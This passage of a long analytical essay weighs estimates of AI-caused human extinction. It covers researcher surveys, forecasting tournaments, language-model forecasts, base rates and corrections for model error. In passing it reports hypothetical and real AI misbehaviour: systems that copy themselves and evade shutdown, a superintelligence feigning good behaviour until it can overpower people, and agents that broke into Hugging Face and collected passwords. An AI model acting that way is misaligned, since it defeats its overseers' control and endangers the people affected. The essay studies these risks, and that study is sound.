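| A little | 15 | 60 percent | 0 percent | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 percent | 10 percent | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 percent | 3 percent | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 percent | 20 percent | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again, so one would expect their estimates to change less. The drop among the experts comes from only two people. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody ran a comparison event with a sceptic as the main speaker, which might have moved newcomers' estimates just as far in the other direction. The result is better evidence that newcomers' estimates are easy to change than that their new estimates are more accurate.

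### Extinction, disempowerment and smaller catastrophes

The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, though newspapers often describe the results as the chance of extinction. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to cover every outcome that is effectively the end of humanity. It admits that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind.

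The published averages are therefore upper limits on the average estimate for extinction. The 2023 mean for extinction alone would be about 8 percent if respondents thought extinction made up half of the total, and about 4 percent if they thought it made up a quarter. One attendee of the Summit on Existential Security put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. People also disagree about what counts as disempowerment, so an estimate can leave out outcomes that others would include. One attendee did not count a future in which AI systems are in charge but human preferences still have a major influence on what happens.

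*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers disasters much smaller than extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, meaning something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

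The study counts harms far smaller than extinction, so it is less relevant to MIRI's figure than its "business as usual" condition, which is close to no policy response, would suggest. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The AI systems of 2026 could conceivably cause losses on that scale through cyberattacks, without any superintelligence.

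NDTV reduced the results to a single 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm, which is also misleading. The ratings imply an overall chance of more than 10 percent, but how much more depends on how the risks are related, which the ratings do not show. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9^18). But the risks in the study overlap a great deal. For example, competition between companies could lead to the release of a model with dangerous capabilities, and one disaster would count under both headings.

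### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk put the main AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each. The median answer was 10 percent, and answers from the middle 90 percent of the models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The human answers from 2023 varied five times as much. In 88 percent of the responses, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

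The models did not reach their answers independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include reports of the AI Impacts surveys, and then adjust how they respond to sensitive questions. In 18 percent of cases, their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Counting the models' answers as evidence in addition to the researchers' answers therefore partly counts the same evidence twice.

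Statisticians can estimate how many independent opinions a group of related ones is worth. If n estimates all have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is c, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. For 241 models, the formula gives the equivalent of 2 independent models if the correlation is 0.5, and only about 10 if it is 0.1. The formula also applies to people. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues share some of their errors, so 2,778 researchers are equivalent to far fewer than 2,778 independent judges.

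Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive. More capable models might estimate the danger more accurately, or they might reproduce more faithfully what worried experts have written. Estimates from newer models varied less than those from older ones but were not higher, and longer reasoning hardly changed the results.

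### Summarising many answers

The choice of average can change a survey's headline more than a year of news about AI. Suppose five researchers give 1, 5, 10, 50 and 95 percent. The median is 10 percent and the mean is 32 percent. Forecasters often use a third average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the fifth root because there are five people, and convert the result back to a probability:

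(1/99 × 5/95 × 10/90 × 50/50 × 95/5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.257, which is a probability of 0.257 / 1.257, or about 20 percent

The three averages respond very differently to extreme answers.

| Answers, in percent | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 50, 95 | 10 percent | 32 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.001, 5, 10, 50, 95 | 10 percent | 32 percent | 6 percent |
| 1, 5, 10, 50, 99.99 | 10 percent | 33 percent | 47 percent |

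The median describes the typical researcher well, but it does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. It would stay at 10 percent even if the two most worried people became certain of doom. The mean reflects how high the high answers are, but it barely changes if an optimist says 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent. It is the right average for someone who thinks that one of the five answers is correct and has no idea which, just as the average over all eight worlds was right in the discussion of Carlsmith's steps.

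The geometric mean of odds reflects the large difference of opinion between 1 percent and 0.001 percent. It also handles new evidence consistently. If all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the group's odds double too. But answers very close to 0 or 100 percent strongly affect the result, and a single answer of exactly 0 or 100 percent makes the method useless. The 2023 survey contains answers of both 0 and 100 percent, so an analyst would first have to replace them with less extreme ones, and the result would depend on the replacements.

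## What do forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms find?

Forecasting tournaments try to get more careful answers than surveys do by rewarding accuracy, and some also make people defend their numbers to others who disagree. The largest tournament on threats to humanity produced lower figures than the surveys of researchers did. Its median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts.

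### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked them to write explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction".

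The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined teams that mixed the two groups. In the last stage, they read another team's summary of the arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations as well as for accuracy.

It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. A few thousand people whom an AI kept alive in captivity would therefore count as extinct. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

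| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01 percent | 0.73 percent | 2.13 percent |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.38 percent |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02 percent | 1.1 percent | 3 percent |

Many arguments for a low figure were about how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team pointed out that about 10,000 people, twice the extinction threshold, belong to tribes with no outside contact, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which are not enough of a threat to be worth exterminating. Those arguing for a higher figure answered that an AI could kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air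 to stop metal from corroding.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although both groups had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* partly blamed the format. They had exchanged written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the subject. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

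A better format might not have closed the gap. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement probably came from different general views of how fragile the world is. The institute's recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about existential risk, compared with only 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts' figure of 3 percent may therefore be higher than AI experts in general would have given.

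### Scoring a forecast that nobody may live to check

Tournaments usually measure forecasting skill by comparing predictions with events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, an extinction forecast of 0.38 percent will score 0.00001, one of 3 percent will score 0.0009, and one of 95 percent will score 0.90.

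Forecasts of human extinction can only be scored if humanity survives, so a forecaster gets the best score by answering 0 percent, whatever they believe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes the same point about the usual method in forecasting research, which is to "set a deadline and wait".

Humanity's survival counts against a high estimate with an early deadline. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance of extinction by the end of 2030 and another gives almost none. If people are still alive in 2031, the odds that the second person was right should double. Survival would be much weaker evidence against a figure like MIRI's, which has no deadline and depends on when somebody builds a superintelligence.

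Betting has a similar problem. Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out when everyone is dead, so its price would stay near zero even if most traders expected extinction. An optimist can get around this by paying first. Suppose she gives a pessimist $100 today, and he promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. If a safe investment would have turned her $100 into $150, she gains on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 25 percent. If he could otherwise have borrowed at the same rate, he gains when the risk is above 25 percent. Their agreement shows that she puts the risk below 25 percent and he puts it above. But she also has to consider whether he will go bankrupt, and he benefits only if he spends the money before extinction, so the terms reflect more than the risk from AI.

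Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* also discusses this method as a way around the problem that forecasters can't be paid if humanity goes extinct.

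The method could work if people who understand a question well can also predict how other thoughtful people will answer it. There is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The fifth of participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.09 percent for the 16 superforecasters among them and 0.24 percent for the five AI experts.

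These lower figures are weak evidence that the true risk is low. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small group who have discussed forecasts with one another at length. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what a group believes, even if the group is wrong.

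### What would change their minds?

Another substitute is to find a question that will be answered soon and whose answer should change people's estimates of extinction. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to look for such questions. Its report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", appeared in 2024.

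According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A large population living permanently under the control of AI would count only if its economy had also collapsed. To check that this definition had not created the disagreement, the institute also asked for the chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within five years. The worried group's median was 32 percent, and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

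The participants then searched for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. The sceptics should become more worried if the answer is yes, and the other group less worried if it is no. But the participants' answers implied that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 collected passwords and access to other systems, but a yes requires all three abilities.

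Early evidence can do little to settle the disagreement because the two sides expect similar things to happen soon. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 short-term indicators.

They disagreed much more about what would happen after 2030 and about which side had to prove its case. The sceptics reasoned that threats to the whole species have been rare, so they wanted strong evidence that AI is an exception. The worried participants thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous enough that the sceptics should have to show it was safe. Best of AI's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), which summarises a Vox article, lists both disagreements and rules out missing information as the main cause. Rosenberg (2025) later published the work in an academic journal as *Belief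 updating in AI-risk debates*.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Their medians were 30 and 40 percent for AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. Because this range of outcomes is broader than extinction, the similar medians don't show that the sceptics expect extinction eventually. But a forecast for 2100 may understate how much a sceptic agrees with someone whose estimate has no deadline.

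### Who underestimated AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI, though, and the superforecasters had done so by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

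| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

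On average, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7 percent to what happened and experts gave 24.6 percent, about two and a half times as much, as Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* also reports. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four probably reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people had expected, so the true ratio is much smaller.

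The results do not show which group is right about extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', although the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The more worried group did better on the AI questions, but a person can predict test scores well and still misjudge whether a very capable system would kill everyone.

A survey after the tournament suggests how much this mistake matters. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among about 20 AI experts. Some of the increase may come from other dangers, because the new question did not say that AI had to be the cause. Even when superforecasters assumed that AGI was coming, their median was much lower than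 the experts', so most of the disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be.

Some other forecasters with good records are more worried. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that the forecasting website Metaculus and the group Samotsvety did especially well in the blogger Scott Alexander's annual contest two years in a row, and that both give higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, another reader guessed that Samotsvety's members had more technical knowledge and had thought about the question for longer. Two examples that a reader happened to notice are weak evidence, but they make it harder to treat 0.38 percent as the view of good forecasters in general.

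### Newer forecasts

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks the same people for forecasts. Its 339 experts come from industry, universities and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel gave forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. It gave them for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

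The first row below comes from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and the next two from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Panel experts, slow progress | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
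| Panel experts, rapid progress | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Four leading AI models, September 2026 | 0.47 percent | 6 percent | 12.3 percent |

The panel's figures set a rough upper limit on the probability of extinction, which it was not asked about, because almost any route to extinction would at some point kill a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert would therefore put extinction from AI by 2100 at no more than about 5 percent, or 10 percent if AI surpassed people by 2030. These figures leave out disempowerment without mass death. They are also lower than the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 for a catastrophe, despite four years of rapid progress. The panel is larger than the 2022 group and has different members, so the lower figures do not show that anyone became less worried.

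Forecasters can check their predictions about smaller disasters. The median panel expert put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 percent. Such events might show whether AI accidents are becoming more frequent and how governments react to them, but they would be a poor guide to the risk from a superintelligence that behaves well until it can overpower humanity.

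Predictions of other people's answers can also mislead when someone reports them carelessly. The panel's first survey asked what share of panellists would call AI progress slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that 60 percent or 10 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", the expected share is 35 percent, but the chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" is 50 percent. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers spotted the error and the institute corrected it.

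Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. Hadshar's write-up of the 2022 tournament quotes two Metaculus figures for a disaster caused by a failure of AI before 2100. Users gave a 3.99 percent chance that it would kill more than 10 percent of humanity and a 1.9 percent chance that it would kill more than 95 percent. They apparently thought that nearly half of the disasters that killed more than 10 percent would also kill more than 95 percent. Even the second figure is not for extinction, because it includes disasters that would leave up to 5 percent of people alive, or about 400 million of today's population. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100 unless the disaster happens first.

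AI systems can now produce such forecasts on demand. Metaculus has released Autocast, a tool that answers any forecasting question a user enters. The writer Richard Hanania tried it out with the company's director of product in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. The last row of the table comes from a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, with forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits a probability with its reasons. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (Astra).

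The same month, The Independent used a different AI forecasting system to estimate the chance that AI would end humanity within ten years. The Arabic-language news site Felesteen reports that the estimate was 0.85 percent, or about 1 in 118. The system analyzed the question from 41 angles, made 108 searches and drew on about 52 million data points. It described three ways the danger could grow: people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, companies disrupting work and institutions faster than people can adapt, and AI systems that treat human intervention as an obstacle.

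This figure covers almost the same event and period as Hubinger's "more than 10 percent", so the two conflict. No method can estimate this risk to two decimal places. None of the 52 million data points records an extinction caused by AI. The 41 angles also came from a single system, so an error in how it reasons about unprecedented events could affect all of them.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill on ordinary questions. That is a reason to take AI forecasts seriously on near-term elections or prices, where events soon show who was right. But AI forecasts of extinction are as hard to check as anyone else's.

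### Do the forecasts assume a policy response?

Like most of the survey answers, these forecasts reflect whatever policy responses people expected. In the 2022 tournament, some teams argued that regulation would reduce the risk, and others doubted it. Some members of the 2026 panel expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

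As with the surveyed researchers, a forecaster's overall estimate limits how far they can agree with MIRI about a world without a policy response. To put the risk in that world above 90 percent, the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament would have to be at least 99.6 percent sure of a response that removed nearly all the danger, and the typical AI expert about 97 percent sure. Some of the worried participants in "Roots of Disagreement" could agree with MIRI more easily. A participant with an overall estimate of 20 percent would need to be only 78 percent sure of such a response, if the whole 20 percent were for extinction.

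MIRI's figure has no deadline, which complicates this comparison, because a superforecaster might expect AI to become dangerous only after 2100. The survey after the tournament also asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070, and the superforecasters' median was still only 3 percent.

Forecasters could ask directly about the risk with and without a policy response. The MIT study of 24 kinds of AI risk made this comparison for disasters smaller than extinction. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the number of risks above 10 percent fell from 18 to 5 when the experts assumed practical safety measures.

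The institute has also begun to ask AI models for forecasts under different policies. These deserve less trust than the same models' overall forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts its author consulted expect gradual improvement but think the models are still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

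## Can an estimate stay above 90 percent once model error and disagreement are counted?

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases (the reference class), and then adjust it. MIRI's figure comes from a theoretical argument instead, so a base rate would be a useful check on it. But there is no direct reference class, because people have never shared a planet with anything more intelligent than themselves.

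### Looking for a base rate

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected the closest cases he could find. The table gives his results for a fifty-year period. He weighted the averages because he trusts some measures more than others. The last column uses the geometric mean of odds.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
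| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67 percent | 6.7 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06 percent | 0.005 percent | 0.0004 percent |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3 percent | 3.9 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Nearly 0 to 58.5 percent | 2.3 percent | 0.06 percent |

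The 67 percent is the share of genera (groups of related species) of large animals that died out after humans arrived. The share of individual species was 50 percent. The averages are much lower partly because Freitas-Groff also includes 50 percent divided by eight, or about 6 percent, since humans are, as far as he knows, the only one of the eight living great ape species to have caused widespread extinctions. He also includes 50 percent divided by the roughly 450 species of primate, or about 0.1 percent. But the arrival of a superintelligence would resemble the arrival of humans more than the arrival of gorillas, and his figures for the impact of humans alone run from 16 to 67 percent.

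A pessimist could choose a narrower reference class, the other human species alive when ours spread across the world, and get 100 percent, because all of them have died out. Researchers dispute how much our ancestors had to do with it. An optimist could get a low figure by grouping warnings about AI with past predictions of the end of the world. Liam Robins, the blogger who published his calculations, used that class to lower his estimate in 2025 but dropped it in 2026. He now prefers the class of cases in which leading experts warn that their own field could cause extinction, and he finds only one besides AI, nuclear weapons.

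Critics call this exchange "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparisons a high figure depends on. None of his classes gives a figure above 67 percent. He combines them in different ways and gets a probability of extinction from AI by 2070 between 0.01 and 17 percent, with averages from 0.03 to 4 percent. His figures for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are much higher, from 5 to 60 percent. So his base rates support worry about disempowerment more than about extinction.

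The class of earlier inventions also shows how much these results depend on assumptions. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption about unknown frequencies, under which n threatening inventions without an extinction imply a risk of:

0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven such inventions give an estimate of 6.25 percent and 81 give 0.6 percent, so the estimate depends mostly on how many inventions someone considers threatening. The record also could not have included an extinction, because no one would have survived to keep it.

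### Can anyone justify a number?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects using such estimates as a basis for government action. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory, or a record of good judgement, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

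They contrast AI with car insurance, where past frequencies are a good enough guide. An insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent if it used a different set of drivers, but that is accurate enough for its business. We cannot learn from the extinction of animals or the Industrial Revolution whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and physics helps them work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for technical progress or politics.

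The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent for extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that a good record on other questions would not show whose number to trust. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and another knew it too but never answered below 1 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to establish with the Brier score that the first was better. In practice, scoring therefore could not identify a forecaster who inflates one-in-a-million risks to 1 percent.

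This last argument works better against estimates of 1 percent than against estimates of 95 percent. If a forecaster regularly gave 95 percent to events that happen a tenth of the time, a handful of forecasts would be enough to reveal the problem. A figure like MIRI's can't be checked this way because there are no similar events to score.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of these estimates. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not meet this standard. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they expect restrictions to increase the risk.

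A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot know that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that a sensible policy should also work well if the risk is high. They answered that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a political principle, and others would apply it differently. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is equally sceptical of the forecasts, told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. On that view, the companies should have to justify themselves. Véliz thinks the numbers vary so much because "we are clueless", but she also suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than those with higher estimates.

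Another reader's objection applies to estimates that assume no policy response. We can estimate the danger from asteroids if people do nothing, and then ask how much action would help. But AI exists only because of human action, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want a product that does what they ask. A world with powerful AI and no attempt at safety is therefore unrealistic. MIRI's condition avoids this problem if it excludes only government action and joint action by companies, and leaves each company's own safety work in place. An estimate that excludes that work too will be too high.

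The essay's argument applies equally to an estimate of 0.01 percent, so it does not show that 95 percent is too high. But it does give good reason to doubt any theory in this field, because nobody has been able to test one, and an estimate of 95 percent leaves very little room for doubt.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

The simplest way to include that doubt is to treat the model as something that may be right or wrong. Let M be the probability that the model gives, A the probability that someone would give if the model were wrong, and t their trust in the model, meaning the chance that it is right. Then:

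overall probability = t × M + (1 − t) × A

Suppose the model gives 99 percent.

| Trust in the model | Overall, if the alternative is 1 percent | If it is 10 percent | If it is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 89 percent | 90 percent | 94 percent |
| 80 percent | 79 percent | 81 percent | 89 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent |

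If the probability of extinction is 10 percent when the model is wrong, the overall figure reaches 90 percent only if the model has about a 90 percent chance of being right. Raising the model's own estimate to 100 percent lowers that requirement only to 89 percent. Raising the alternative estimate from 10 to 50 percent lowers it more, to about 82 percent. Someone who doubts MIRI's argument might still think that rushing to build superintelligence is very dangerous, so 50 percent is a possible alternative for a world without a policy response. But it would have to be a probability of extinction, and Christiano's coin-flip estimate for the fastest path is a probability of takeover.

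In *How can one rationally have very high or very low*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one contributor gave a "fuzzy" overall figure of 90 percent or more, with about 10 percent reserved for model error. The contributor thought this allowance was about as likely to be too large as too small. But if the model gives 99 percent, and the figure would be 10 percent or less if the model is wrong, reserving much more than 10 percent for error brings the overall figure below 90 percent.

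Others allow for error without calculating it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives some probability to advanced AI arriving after 2045, partly in case its author is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because intelligent people disagree. A later arrival would leave more time for alignment research, so doubt about dates is also a reason to lower an estimate of extinction.

Robins shows how large the correction can be. His own model gives 42.22 percent. He gave that figure a weight of 40 percent and gave the remaining 60 percent to the superforecasters' median of 0.88 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

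0.4 × 42.22 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 17.4 percent

The two figures describe different events, since the superforecasters were estimating the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die. He also admits that the 60 percent is largely arbitrary. A year earlier he gave the superforecasters 80 percent, which would now produce 9 percent. His 2025 total, which he now gives as 3.38 percent, was so low because he also made deductions for failed prophecies and for the silence of industry and government insiders. He withdrew the second deduction after deciding that insiders can miss a danger, or see it and continue anyway.

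Robins's method of combining the figures matters as much as the weights he gave them. If he had averaged the odds geometrically with the same weights, he would have got 5 percent instead of 17. For the model that gives 99 percent, with 80 percent trust in the model and an alternative estimate of 10 percent, the geometric method gives 96 percent instead of 81. But as with the survey answers, the ordinary average is the right one when only one of the figures can be correct, so MIRI's leaders could not use the geometric method to keep a figure above 90 percent after accounting for doubts about their own theory.

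Hinton makes a larger adjustment than Robins. In a Q&A with METR in June 2024, he put his independent impression of the risk above 50 percent and his all-things-considered estimate at 10 to 20 percent. If his own impression was exactly 50 percent and he took everyone else's view to be 5 percent, he gave his own view a weight of 11 to 33 percent. Someone using the same weights and the same 5 percent figure for others could not reach 90 percent even if their own model put the risk at 100 percent.

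Accounting for model error also raises very low estimates. Leaving policy aside, someone who thinks MIRI's argument has a 5 percent chance of being right, and puts the risk at 0.38 percent if it is wrong, should estimate about 5 percent overall. To stay at 0.38 percent, they must be at least 99.6 percent sure that the argument is wrong. A sceptic who argues that the future is hard to predict can hardly be that sure.

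### How much should disagreement count?

Some researchers conclude that everyone's estimate should be between 10 and 90 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, does not expect his estimate to leave that range before people have either survived or died, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavred. He used to answer "10 to 90 percent" because he could not narrow it down after years of thought, but then decided that the honest answer was the middle. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent, assuming that AI powerful enough to transform the world arrived very soon.

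A thought experiment in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) helps to explain what Irving's 50 percent means. Someone is about to roll a die but has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and the middle of that range is about 42 percent. That is a reasonable figure to bet on, but it doesn't show that seeing the other three sides could change the estimate a great deal.

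Taking the middle of a range works only if the range is well justified. If Irving had thought the risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 90 percent, the ordinary midpoint would be 45 percent, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale of odds would be about 3 percent. Knowing little about a danger also doesn't make it at least 10 percent likely. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, which few people would call 10 percent likely merely because they can't rule it out. The lower limit for AI needs evidence, such as the plans of companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

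The upper limit has a stronger basis, because many things would have to be true for everyone to die. But it does not directly contradict MIRI's figure, which assumes no policy response. Irving's 50 percent could be the average of a 5 percent risk with a response and a 95 percent risk without one, if he thought both futures equally likely. Karnofsky's range is for takeover, so the limit for extinction is stricter. If a takeover is at most 90 percent likely and would lead to extinction at most 90 percent of the time, the probability of extinction by that route is at most 81 percent.

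Defenders of high estimates say that uncertainty about how events will unfold does not imply even odds on how they will end. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagined pilots who have lost all control of an airliner except the throttle. They cannot predict its path, but they know that it will eventually stop and that few of the possible ways of stopping are good. Another argued that someone who knows nothing about how an AI will rearrange the solar system should expect the result to be useless to humans, because nearly all possible arrangements are.

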